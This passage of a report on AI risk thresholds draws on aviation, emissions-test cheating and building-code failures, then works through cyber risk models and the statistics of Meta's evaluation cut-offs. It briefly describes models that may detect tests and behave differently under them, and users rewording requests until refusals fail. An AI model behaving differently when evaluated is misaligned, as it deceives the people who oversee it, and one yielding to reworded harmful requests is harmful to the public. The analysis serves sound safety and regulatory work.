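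The FAA accepts that testing every possible state of complex software may be impossible, so manufacturers can instead use "development assurance". This is a planned process for finding and correcting errors in a system's requirements, design and construction, with more rigour where a malfunction would be more dangerous. Aviation therefore uses all three kinds of rule, and its famous number covers only hazards that engineers can treat statistically.

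AI developers could copy the principle that no single failure may lead to catastrophe. A company might, for example, decline to release a model whose only protection against weapons requests is its training to refuse. The arithmetic is harder to copy, because two filters trained on similar data may miss the same dangerous request, so multiplying their failure rates would overstate the protection they give. The FAA's analysis also leaves out sabotage and other intentional acts, whereas many AI threat scenarios begin with someone who wants to cause harm. A determined user will keep rewording a request until one version gets through, and can then share that version with others.

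### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen evaded US limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforced the limits through a laboratory test, and the cars' onboard computers apparently detected when they were connected to the testing equipment. According to The Regulatory Review, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much pollution as people had assumed from the legal limits. The law already banned such "defeat devices", but the ban did little while regulators relied on the test that the device was built to recognise. The deception emerged after a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two Volkswagens on the road.

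The EPA had a similar dispute with makers of heavy truck engines in the 1990s. Those engines had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. They passed, but after some time on the road their computers allegedly adjusted the fuel mixture to make the engines more responsive. The EPA sued in 1998, and the manufacturers disputed the claim but agreed to pay $83 million. Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation, describes this as the agency's largest enforcement settlement up to that time, but it evidently didn't deter Volkswagen from cheating on emissions tests later.

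Companies can also defeat the purpose of an outcome rule without cheating. Coglianese's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) describes early US rules for child-resistant medicine containers. Manufacturers met the standard with containers that adults also struggled to open. Many people then left their aspirin open, which put children at greater risk. Early airbags passed a crash test with dummies the size of an average man, but killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents. Regulators later improved both tests. An AI developer could make the same kind of mistake by promising only a low rate of dangerous answers about biology, because it could keep that promise with a model that refused to help medical students.

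The Volkswagen case is an uncomfortable precedent for AI because some models can also detect when they are being tested. But while someone at Volkswagen had to write the software, a model may learn to behave differently under test without anyone at the company intending it, so regulators would need to check the model even if they trusted the company completely.

Independent testing is also less effective for AI than it was for cars. Cars emit nitrogen oxides on every trip, so anyone with a car and the right instruments can measure them. A catastrophic attack might happen once, after years of ordinary use, or never. Testing two cars was enough to raise the alarm because cars of the same model are nearly identical. An AI developer may change the model, its filters or the tools it can use with every release, so an outsider's findings go out of date much sooner. Outsiders also can't buy the unreleased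 version the company uses internally.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

It can take years to discover that a house leaks. New Zealand's performance-based building code came into force in January 1993. It allowed "alternative solutions" if tests, expert advice or comparison with approved documents indicated that they met the requirements. From the mid-1990s, Mediterranean-style houses became popular, with no eaves and a continuous outer cladding over a timber frame. Builders often left no gap behind the cladding for water to drain away, and from 1995 they often used untreated timber. Wind drove rain through cracks and joints, and the frames rotted.

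The consultancy PwC made the most thorough estimate of the damage in 2009, as Layton reports in *Regulating the Building Industry*. It estimated that 22,000 to 89,000 homes built between 1992 and 2008 were affected, with a consensus figure of 42,000, and that fixing those 42,000 would cost NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 prices. According to *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience*, this was about 6 percent of a year's GDP, and other estimates went as high as NZ$33 billion. When May wrote about the crisis in 2004, more than a decade after the new code took effect, reports suggested that up to 18,000 homes were affected.

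It is less clear that the outcome-based code was to blame. May points out that Vancouver and parts of the United States had similar problems under more prescriptive rules. Vancouver banned the building method until Canada updated its code, and the US model code also changed. May thinks the leaks would probably have occurred in New Zealand under the old rules too, but that someone would very likely have dealt with them before they became a crisis.

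On this account, the checking failed. The law didn't require inspections during construction, and it let developers choose between the local council and private certifiers, some of whom had little training. Neither councils nor certifiers could judge how the new claddings would perform. May describes the result as a race to the bottom in approval standards. A review for the government also found faults in the code itself, which had no objective about providing shelter and too little detail about moisture from outside. The rule therefore left out part of the outcome that mattered to homeowners.

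Layton adds that the NZ$11.3 billion isn't the cost of switching to outcome rules. Adjusting for price rises alone reduces it to NZ$5.6 billion in 1991 money. A proper comparison would also subtract any costs the old rules would have caused and count the benefits of cheaper, more inventive building. He thinks it is just conceivable that the switch produced a net gain. In 2004, New Zealand replaced the regime with one that *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* describes as more conservative but still performance-based.

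The most useful lesson for AI may be how gradually the danger built up. Zuccollo (2012) found that the new house style and the untreated timber were separate decisions, made at different times for different reasons. Such changes removed one defence against damp after another, and people seem to have relied on expectations about the effects rather than evidence. AI developers also revise their models, safeguards and frameworks separately. A company could relax a filter because its model reliably refuses dangerous requests, and later change the training that made the model refuse, without testing the two changes together.

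New Zealand discovered its mistake through damage to houses, which owners could repair. Fire codes also changed in response to failures. May lists US fires that led to new rules, including one that killed 602 people in a Chicago theatre in 1903 and another that killed 492 in a Boston nightclub in 1942. An AI threshold for catastrophic harm has to work without lessons from earlier catastrophes.

### Management rules in practice

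If frontier AI is one of the industries best suited to management rules, it also matters how well those rules have worked elsewhere. Meat processing is a well-documented example. The US government changed its inspection system after a 1993 outbreak of *E. coli* bacteria in restaurant food killed four children. Under the new system, each plant identifies the hazards at every stage of production and the points where it can control them. It then sets a limit for each point, monitors whether the limit is met and corrects any breach. Frontier safety frameworks follow a similar sequence.

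As well as relying on the plants' plans, government inspectors collect samples for *Salmonella*, which government laboratories test against enforceable standards. When May was writing, scientists lacked the data to set such a standard for *E. coli*. Plants did their own testing, and inspectors mainly checked that it was done. One ConAgra plant had repeated problems from January 2001 until the summer of 2002 without inspectors taking action, and the company then recalled 19 million pounds of beef linked to an *E. coli* outbreak. Checks on AI companies are currently closer to the *E. coli* arrangement, because developers run most of the tests and Anthropic's outside reviewers will focus on procedure.

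Management rules also depend on firms acting on what they find. Coglianese and Lazer model this as two decisions. A firm first decides whether to plan by comparing the cost of planning with the expected gain. A 10 percent chance of finding a change worth $1 million, for example, justifies spending up to $100,000 on planning. The firm then decides whether to carry out the plan, which it will do voluntarily only if that is profitable. It won't fix a hazard if the fix would cost it more than it would gain, however valuable the fix would be to the public, so the regulator has to penalise inaction separately. Massachusetts chose not to do this when it required companies to write plans for using less of certain toxic chemicals. The companies didn't have to follow the plans or show them to the public.

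## Working back from a harm to a measurable limit

AI developers can't start from an accident rate, as aviation regulators did, so anyone who wants to limit a model's harm has to estimate it piece by piece. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that the estimate is still worth making, because a capability matters for the harm it could lead to, and a capability threshold set without one may be much too strict for one danger and too lax for another. A risk threshold can use the same unit for every danger, such as expected deaths per year, so a company can put its safety effort where it prevents the most harm. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

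The main objection is that the estimates are unreliable, partly because no single organisation has all the relevant information. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence about possible attackers and weak points in society's defences. A numerical limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low risk estimate, and the uncertainty makes that easy. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage of an attack to a different assessor, so that nobody can steer the overall estimate.

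Koessler and colleagues propose setting a risk threshold first, then working back to a capability that testers can check, a compromise that experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey later mildly supported. A risk model links the two by tracing the routes from a model's capabilities to the harm. It identifies the capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. Because the estimates are so uncertain, Koessler and colleagues want them to inform the choice of capability threshold but not determine it. In 2024 they found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely the harm was. This can make a threshold too strict if, for example, attackers can't get access to the model.

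### The parts of a risk model

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack. Each multiplies four factors:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

AI can increase any of these. It can help people who previously lacked the skill become attackers, automate work so that each attacker makes more attempts, raise the chance of success at each stage, or put larger victims within reach.

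One of the nine covers criminal groups of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized companies through flaws in their public-facing software, then steal data and lock their files for ransom. To estimate how many such groups would exist without AI, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 affiliates of ransomware services. They assumed that about 200 were ten-person groups, that 40 percent of those chose victims of the right size, that 40 percent of those both stole and locked data, and that 29 percent of those got in through software flaws. That left about 10 groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

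Three calculations gave different figures for the number of attempts per group each year: a ceiling of 150 based on staff time, 350 based on known successes, and 400 based on the income needed to keep a group motivated. The final estimate was 200, with a range of 75 to 500. The calculations are not fully independent, because the second and third both assume that 10 percent of attacks succeed, and an error in that rate would make the estimated number of attempts wrong too.

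The most likely values give 10 × 200 × 0.1 = 200 successful attacks a year. The estimate falls to about 8 if the numbers of attackers and attempts are both at the bottom of their ranges, and rises to 2,000 if both are at the top. Ransomware is a common crime that police forces and security companies have studied for years, whereas there is far less evidence for estimating biological attacks.

The chance of success comes from splitting the attack into steps. Murray and colleagues used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining entry, moving through the network and extracting data. They assumed that an attack fails if any necessary step fails, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step, given success at the one before:

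P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …

AI therefore makes the most difference at the steps where attackers usually fail. A step that already succeeds 95 percent of the time has little room to improve, and Murray and colleagues didn't ask their experts about steps with a success rate of 85 percent or more.

The last factor, harm per success, varies widely. In the sources for the ransomware model, the average ransom in 2024 was about $30,000 for affiliates of one well-known gang, but $330,000 for victims of roughly the relevant size. A few extreme attacks may also account for much of the total harm, and people asked to estimate an average tend to neglect them. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds some amount.

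The AI models available in October 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The main cause varied between scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. In the other two scenarios, espionage by elite state hackers and ransomware against large companies, expected harm appeared to fall. This was partly an effect of the method, because the estimates with AI had narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the skewed estimates without it, which lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

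A set of scenarios also leaves out some of the ways a harm could happen. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, who noted that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk. A lower bound can help to compare safeguards, but showing that risk is below a safety limit requires an upper bound. The limit must also cover the same range of scenarios as the estimate. US regulators of rocket launches once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards, and later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. A developer that modelled one route to a biological attack and compared the result with a limit meant for every route would pass too easily.

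### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose attackers attempt a certain kind of catastrophic attack 20 times a year, and each attempt has four stages with success rates of 50, 40, 50 and 10 percent. The overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1 percent, which gives 0.2 expected successes a year. A regulator decides that a new model may add at most 0.1 expected successes a year.

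If the model raises the chance of success at the first stage from 50 to 60 percent, it multiplies the overall chance by 1.2. Expected successes rise from 0.2 to 0.24, and the added 0.04 is within the limit. If it instead raises the chance at the last stage from 10 to 30 percent, it multiplies the overall chance by 3. Expected successes rise to 0.6, and the added 0.4 is four times the limit. Experts could reasonably disagree about which case is closer to the truth, so plausible estimates fall on both sides of the limit.

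Working backwards, the limit corresponds to a multiplier of 1.5, because half of 0.2 is 0.1. The developer now needs a test result that corresponds to a multiplier of 1.5, and that result becomes the capability threshold. But the answer also depends on the number of attempts, which no test of the model can measure:

| Attempts per year | Added successes if the model multiplies the chance by 1.2 | By 1.5 | By 3 |
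|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 |

With 5 attempts a year, a model would have to triple the chance of success to reach the limit, but with 100 attempts, a model that raises the chance by a fifth exceeds it. This is why Koessler and colleagues want companies to state the added risk in absolute terms. They point out that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks.

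The same arithmetic can set a target for safeguards. Suppose the model triples the chance of success, but only for attackers who get past its safeguards. Each attempt made with its help then adds 0.02 expected successes, so the limit allows five such attempts out of 20. The safeguards would therefore have to prevent attackers from getting the model's help in at least three-quarters of attempts. Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers had full access, because determined users could still get round the safeguards of leading models. Their results therefore don't account for any reduction in risk from safeguards.

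### Bayesian networks

Multiplying factors works well when they are largely independent, but in practice they are often connected. A Bayesian network represents these connections as a diagram. Each node is a variable with several possible states, and each arrow runs from one variable to another that it influences. Every node has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it.

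*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these networks to set cyber thresholds. It sketches a network for phishing, the use of messages that trick people into giving attackers information or access. The network links variables such as the AI's command of language and the quality of email filters to the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. The sketch is only an illustration, so the numbers that follow are invented too.

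Suppose half of fluent phishing emails get past the filter, and employees open 30 percent of those that do. For clumsy emails, the figures are 20 and 10 percent. Employees therefore open 15 percent of the fluent emails sent and 2 percent of the clumsy ones. If 40 percent of phishing emails are fluent, employees open 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 2 = 7.2 percent of all phishing emails sent. If a new AI model raises the fluent share to 80 percent, that rate rises to 12.4 percent. The network can also be used to reason from an opened email back to its type. With a fluent share of 40 percent, a phishing email that an employee has opened has an 83 percent chance of being fluent.

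A simpler model might multiply the average rate of getting past the filter (32 percent) by the average opening rate (18 percent) to get 5.8 percent. That is a fifth too low, because the emails that get past the filter tend to be the ones that people open. According to the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent in this way, rarely with good reason. But an AI model that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at hiding it.

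The networks soon become unwieldy. Ten factors have 45 possible pairings, and a node with five influences, each with three possible states, needs a table of 243 rows. Standard networks also don't allow loops, so they can't directly represent attackers and defenders reacting to each other. Murray and colleagues, who also used Bayesian networks, left out new defences because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster.

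To serve as a threshold, the network's last node could have states such as "high" and "intolerable", and the developer would act when the probability of "intolerable" became too large. Jackson and colleagues find that this is not yet practical, because there is no standard method for turning test results into the probabilities a network needs. Experts currently supply most of those probabilities.

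### Asking experts

A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the procedure Murray and colleagues followed. They chose two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, and ranked the tasks by difficulty. Experts then estimated each factor, assuming that attackers had an AI able to solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. The team drew many random combinations from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible totals. In principle, a developer could use the result to find the hardest task a model may solve before estimated harm exceeds a limit.

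The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked only on the ransomware scenario for smaller companies, which required up to 50 sets of estimates from each expert. Each set included a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their differences in an online workshop and gave a second round of estimates.

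The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable models, which matter most. Murray and colleagues then checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they took their colleagues' views seriously. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38, which suggests that some were overconfident or underconfident. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of their estimate without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting figure.

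Experts are expensive, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different specialists. On the scenario the human experts had also done, the model's probabilities were within 6 percent of theirs on average, but its quantities were up to 70 percent lower, and its figure for the total increase in risk was in places less than a tenth of theirs. The model also sometimes predicted less harm from an AI that could solve harder tasks. If predicted harm rises and falls as capability increases, it might cross a limit several times, which would leave no clear place for a capability threshold.

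The simulated specialists' answers varied less than the human specialists' did, but that doesn't make them more accurate. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found the same pattern on a much broader question. The middle 90 percent of estimates ran from 3.5 to 15.8 percent for language models and from 0 to 70 percent for 1,321 AI researchers. Language models are trained on much of the same text, so their agreement may reflect what people have written more than what is true.

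Human experts have made large errors too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity predicted that AI would not match top virology teams at troubleshooting until after 2030, but later testing showed that it already had. Similarly, when Lohn and Jackson modelled phishing in 2022, they expected 30 percent of targets to click on messages from human experts, and AI matched that rate only under their most optimistic assumptions. In a 2024 experiment described by Jackson and colleagues, 54 percent of targets clicked on automated messages, which matched the human experts in the same study, compared with 12 percent for ordinary phishing. Two cases don't prove a general bias, but both forecasts underestimated AI, and a threshold based on either would have come too late.

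### Whether a score stands for the danger

A test has construct validity if its score reflects the thing it is meant to measure. A score can be precise without being valid, just as a bathroom scale can give the same weight every morning without measuring fitness. A test used to set a threshold is valid if a model that scores above the cut-off would make an attack more likely and one that scores below it would not.

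Biology tests show how wide the gap can be between a test score and the harm it is meant to limit. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used human experts' scores as the level at which a model becomes a concern. On BioLP-Bench, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in written laboratory procedures, the experts scored 38.4 percent and the best model 45.1 percent. This is good evidence that the model can spot errors on paper about as well as a specialist. But someone trying to make a weapon also has to obtain materials, handle them and notice when something goes wrong at the bench. The score covers one factor in one stage of a risk model, and the experts' average is a convenient reference point that wasn't derived from a level of harm.

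Murray and colleagues had the same difficulty in cybersecurity, where tests are plentiful. They looked at about two dozen sets of test tasks and rejected most of them, often because the questions were multiple choice or another AI did the marking. Neither of the two they kept covers social engineering (manipulating people), although several of their scenarios depend on it. For those scenarios, the language model making the estimates therefore had to estimate how well an AI would deceive an employee from its success at technical puzzles.

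Developers design most tests to be repeatable and to compare models, but a risk model has to represent what happens when a determined person uses the AI against a victim who fights back. The workshop experts saw specialists' estimates partly as a way to make up for this difference. Relying on those estimates moves the uncertainty from the test to the specialist's judgement, where it is harder to see.

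A few companies have chosen measures closer to an attacker's effort. Magic, a coding start-up, set one of its cyber thresholds at a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new software flaws or breaking into critical infrastructure. In its first framework, in 2023, OpenAI suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled how quickly people completed key hacking tasks, but the company later dropped the figure. Cost and speed correspond fairly directly to the number of attempts in a risk model. Trials that compare people with and without a model's help can measure both. Any cut-off has to allow for random variation in test scores.

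The risk model needs checking as well. Jackson and colleagues recommend borrowing several checks from psychology, including whether the model covers all the important variables, agrees with other measures and predicts new incidents. Predicting new incidents is the most convincing check, and it is possible for ordinary cybercrime. In early 2025, for example, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. Researchers could give a risk model only the information available before then and see whether it predicted anything similar.

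Nobody can run this check for catastrophes. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the events that AI risk models are meant to prevent haven't happened. Researchers can still vary the inputs to see which ones change the result, or build several models and compare them. Two models may disagree about the amount of harm and still rank the safeguards in the same order, which the workshop paper counts as a good sign. Agreement on the ranking helps a company choose between safeguards, but a threshold depends on the amount of harm.

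### The choice of baseline

Any estimate of added risk depends on the baseline. Suppose that in the invented example a rival has already released a model that triples attackers' chance of success, raising expected successes from 0.2 to 0.6 a year. A second company then finishes a model that helps attackers equally. Its model adds 0.4 expected successes a year compared with a world without AI, which exceeds the limit, but almost none compared with what attackers can already use.

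Jackson and colleagues object to the second comparison, which they find in most frontier safety frameworks, because a moving baseline can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. Koessler and colleagues similarly warn that if a company's estimate also allows for models its competitors are expected to release, each company can justify its own recklessness by pointing to the recklessness it expects from the others.

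Developers reply that the comparison with existing models shows what a release changes. If attackers already have equivalent help, holding back a second model protects nobody, and its developer may lose customers to companies with weaker safeguards. That reasoning works for the immediate effect of one company's decision, but it fails for the companies together. In the example, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change almost nothing, yet withdrawing both would prevent 0.4 expected successes a year. The argument also depends on the existing help remaining available. If the rival later improves its safeguards, the second model becomes the attackers' best option, even though its developer approved it as harmless.

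A company could report both figures. The increase over a fixed baseline shows how much danger has built up, and the increase over existing models shows how much this release adds. But the fixed baseline is getting harder to measure. Murray and colleagues built theirs mostly from data covering the previous two or three years, before criminals had widely adopted AI. As AI becomes part of ordinary criminal work, there will be fewer attacks without AI to count, and according to the workshop paper, researchers may have to recruit people and test them with and without the model. Regulators who want a pre-AI baseline would do well to record one soon.

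### How large a risk is, and how much is acceptable

Better data could in principle show how many attacks a model will add, but someone would still have to decide how many are too many. Koessler and colleagues describe three ways regulators in other industries have made this decision. Some look at the risks people already accept, such as those of driving. Most seem to copy limits from other industries or countries. A few weigh costs against benefits.

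Regulators have come to agree widely on some limits by copying one another, and many allow a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death to an individual. They agree much less about disasters. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances treats a yearly chance of one in a million as acceptable. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels requires one in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. An AI regulator that borrowed a limit for disasters would therefore have to choose between very different numbers.

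Weighing costs and benefits is no easier. Maritime regulators worked out how much benefit should justify the risk of one death by looking at aviation, using airlines' revenue to measure benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, because much of the value of a scientific discovery never reaches the company whose model helped make it.

The people who bear the risk have little say in it. Jackson and colleagues count most AI cyber risks as involuntary because the companies or governments that control them are separate from the people affected, and public opinion takes time to change safety standards. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds. Until regulators do so, companies set thresholds implicitly each time they release a model.

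Some of these value judgements look like technical choices. Suppose that six of nine experts think a model multiplies attackers' chance of success by 1.2, and three think it multiplies it by 3. In the invented example, the median estimate is then an extra 0.04 successes a year, which is within the limit of 0.1, but the mean is 0.16, which exceeds it. The human estimates in the ransomware study were skewed in the same way, with a mean above the 75th percentile. Whether to act on the median, the mean or the worst plausible case depends on how cautious society wants to be, and the analyst who writes the report has no special authority to decide that.

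Britain's nuclear regulator uses two limits. It treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Many industries use a similar middle band, where a company must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Because this band spans a factor of 100, an estimate near the middle can be wrong by almost a factor of ten in either direction and the true risk will still fall within the band. The ransomware estimate could vary by a factor of more than 250, even though there are years of data on that crime.

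## Tests run on the model and the statistics of a cut-off

Cybersecurity is the easiest dangerous skill to test directly, because a computer can check whether a break-in worked. Meta's framework sets a numerical cut-off for it, and Meta published the results of applying that cut-off to two models in 2026.

### Meta's cyber tests

Meta begins with simple "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must find a hidden string of text by exploiting a flaw in a program or machine. Each puzzle has a single target, few defences and a short solution. Meta sorts the puzzles into categories, such as cryptography and web security, and measures how often the model solves them within ten attempts. If the model scores below 75 percent in every category, Meta rates it "moderate or lower" and doesn't require harder tests. If it reaches 75 percent in even one category, Meta provisionally rates it "high"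 and won't deploy it until the harder tests are done.

Those tests are meant to resemble real attacks. The model might have to break into a network of several machines with standard defences, or find and exploit a serious flaw in a large, widely used program. Meta confirms the "high" rating if the model has "reliable and consistent success". One of its examples is completing at least one difficult network attack within ten attempts without setting off an alarm.

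The first Muse Spark model solved forensics puzzles on 84 percent of single attempts, so it passed the 75 percent mark in at least one category and needed the harder tests. It completed none of ten simulated network attacks, and in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 2026, the company rated its cyber risk as moderate. Ten weeks later, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gave results for an updated model:

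| Test | Muse Spark (April) | Muse Spark 1.1 (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 puzzles: solved on a single attempt | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| Cybench: solved within ten attempts | 79.0% | 97.0% |
| CyberGym: known flaws in real software reproduced on a single attempt | 43.5% | 59.0% |
| CyScenarioBench, 10 network attacks: completed at least once in 20 attempts | 0 | 1 |
| ExploitGym, 869 known flaws: turned into a working attack within two hours | Not reported | 5 |
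| Meta's cyber rating before safeguards | Moderate | High, because Meta couldn't rule it out |

Meta has since released newer models, including the Muse Wonder family, which Pogorelec (2026) covers in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*.

### Why an easy test can only clear a model

The puzzles are mainly useful for ruling out the ability to carry out a real attack. A model that can't break into one poorly defended machine is unlikely to get through a well-defended network. But a high score is only weak evidence that a model could do so, because a real attack takes many steps. A model that succeeds at each of ten independent steps 70 percent of the time will complete all ten on only about 3 percent of attempts (0.7¹⁰).

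Irregular, a security company, found this gap when it tested the first Muse Spark for Meta. The model solved 19 of 27 tasks that each tested one kind of skill, but it couldn't combine those skills into a complete attack. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes competent early scouting and some successful break-ins, but no consistent progress beyond them. Meta ran the same tasks with its own software and found no significant difference, so the failure is less likely to have come from one tester's set-up.

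Meta can tolerate many false alarms at this stage because a high score only leads to more testing. The rule about categories produces many of them. Suppose there are six categories of four puzzles each, and a model would solve 60 percent of all puzzles of each kind. It has a 48 percent chance of solving at least three of the four puzzles in any given category, so it has a 98 percent chance of reaching 75 percent in at least one category, and Meta will then test it further.

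A false all-clear is more serious, and it can happen if a model is bad at easy tasks but good at hard ones. Bengio and colleagues describe AI capabilities as "jagged" for this reason. In a set of 40 single-skill tasks, Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded on 78 percent of attempts at the hard tasks but only 63 percent at the medium ones. There were only five hard tasks, so the difference may be partly luck. But people rated the tasks' difficulty, and a test that infers failure on hard tasks from failure on easy ones works only if tasks that are harder for people are also harder for the model.

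### What 75 percent means

The score that Meta uses is called pass@10. It is the chance that a model solves a task at least once in ten independent attempts, averaged over all the tasks. If every task had the same chance of success, p, on each attempt, the formula would be:

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

A pass@10 of 75 percent then corresponds to a p of about 13 percent, so a model could reach Meta's cut-off while failing about seven attempts out of eight. Pass@10 is a sensible way to measure hacking because attackers can often try again, although every failed attempt on a real network increases the risk of being caught.

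A model's chance of success varies from task to task. The first Muse Spark solved Cybench puzzles on 65.4 percent of attempts. If that had been its chance on every puzzle, it would have solved 99.998 percent of them within ten attempts. It actually solved 79.0 percent within ten attempts and 82.2 percent within 30. It solved some puzzles almost every time but never solved seven of the 40.

In the extreme case, a model solves 30 of the 40 puzzles every time and never solves the other ten, so it scores 75 percent whether it has one attempt or ten. A model with a 13 percent chance of solving each puzzle on any attempt would also score about 75 percent with ten attempts. A pass@10 of 75 percent is therefore compatible with any single-attempt score from 13 to 75 percent. The two models pose different dangers, because an attacker who keeps trying can get the second to succeed at almost any task,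 while the first is reliable at certain tasks and useless at the rest.

Testers can run more than ten attempts and calculate how often a random ten of them would include a success. If a model succeeds c times in n attempts at a task, the estimate is:

pass@10 = 1 − C(n − c, 10) ÷ C(n, 10)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If a model succeeds in one of 20 attempts at a task, its pass@10 for that task is 50 percent, because a random 10 of the 20 attempts have an even chance of including the successful one.

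### How much 40 puzzles can show

Suppose a model solves 30 of 40 puzzles within ten attempts, exactly 75 percent. The 40 puzzles are a small sample of all the similar ones that somebody could have written, and with a different 40 the score might have been higher or lower. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error:

√(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 40) = 0.068, or about 7 percentage points

A 95 percent confidence interval usually extends about two standard errors either side of the score. The Wilson method is more accurate for small samples, and it gives an interval of about 60 to 86 percent. The model's true success rate could therefore be well below or well above the cut-off. More attempts at the same puzzles wouldn't narrow the interval much, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of puzzles. Meta would need nearly 300 puzzles to narrow it to 5 points either side of the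 score.

Even this interval is too narrow if the puzzles are related. The 40 Cybench puzzles come from four hacking competitions, and a model that has learned one organiser's favourite tricks may solve several puzzles for the same reason. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tasks by a "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of tasks in each group and r is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 40 puzzles provide about as much information as 21 independent ones. The interval widens to between 54 and 89 percent.

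*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that if the confidence interval overlaps the threshold, the developer should test a larger sample before concluding that the model is below it. With 40 independent puzzles and a 75 percent cut-off, a model would count as below the threshold only if it solved 24 or fewer (60 percent). In a category of four puzzles, it could solve no more than one. Some Cybench categories have four puzzles and one has only two, so Meta's category scores are very rough. Meta publishes confidence intervals for its results, but its rule compares the score itself with 75 percent.

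### When every model passes

Easy tests stop being useful once all the leading models pass them. In Meta's July comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved every Cybench puzzle on a single attempt, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 solved 95 percent. Meta now uses the puzzles only to decide which models go on to harder tests. Every leading model does, so its rating depends entirely on the harder tests.

The harder tests are more realistic but contain fewer tasks, so a score of zero is compatible with a wide range of ability. If a model could complete a share s of all such network attacks, its chance of failing all ten in a random sample would be (1 − s)¹⁰. This stays above 5 percent until s reaches 26 percent. The first Muse Spark's score of zero out of ten was therefore compatible with an ability to complete about a quarter of similar attacks, given 20 attempts at each. The network attacks alone were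 not strong evidence for Meta's moderate rating, though Meta had other evidence, including weaker results than its rivals on CyberGym.

The outcome for Muse Spark 1.1 depended on how Meta interpreted its own rule. The model completed one network attack once in 20 attempts, which is not reliable or consistent. But Meta's example of a high-risk model needs to complete an attack only once in ten attempts, and a model with this record has an even chance of doing so, as calculated above. The five working attacks on ExploitGym are just as hard to classify. They targeted flaws in real software, but the test provides each flaw's location, while Meta's threat scenario requires the model to find the flaw as well as exploit it.

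*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends agreeing on the threshold while designing a test, so that nobody has to debate it after seeing the results. Meta did this for the puzzles, but much less clearly for the harder tests. It couldn't rule out the high rating, so it cautiously adopted it.

Measuring partial progress can be more informative than counting completed attacks. Muse Spark 1.1 gained a first foothold in six of the ten networks, compared with three for its predecessor. In four networks it moved on to other machines or later stages, which its predecessor never did in any. A developer that counted only completed attacks would have seen an increase from zero to one and might have dismissed it as luck.

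### Testing a limit on safeguards

When a developer can't show that a model is weak, it has to show that the safeguards work, which usually means measuring how often they fail. Take xAI's limit of fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions answered. Suppose a tester asks n such questions and the model refuses them all. If its true rate of answering were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 1 in 20, the chance falls below 5 percent at 59 questions:

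0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048

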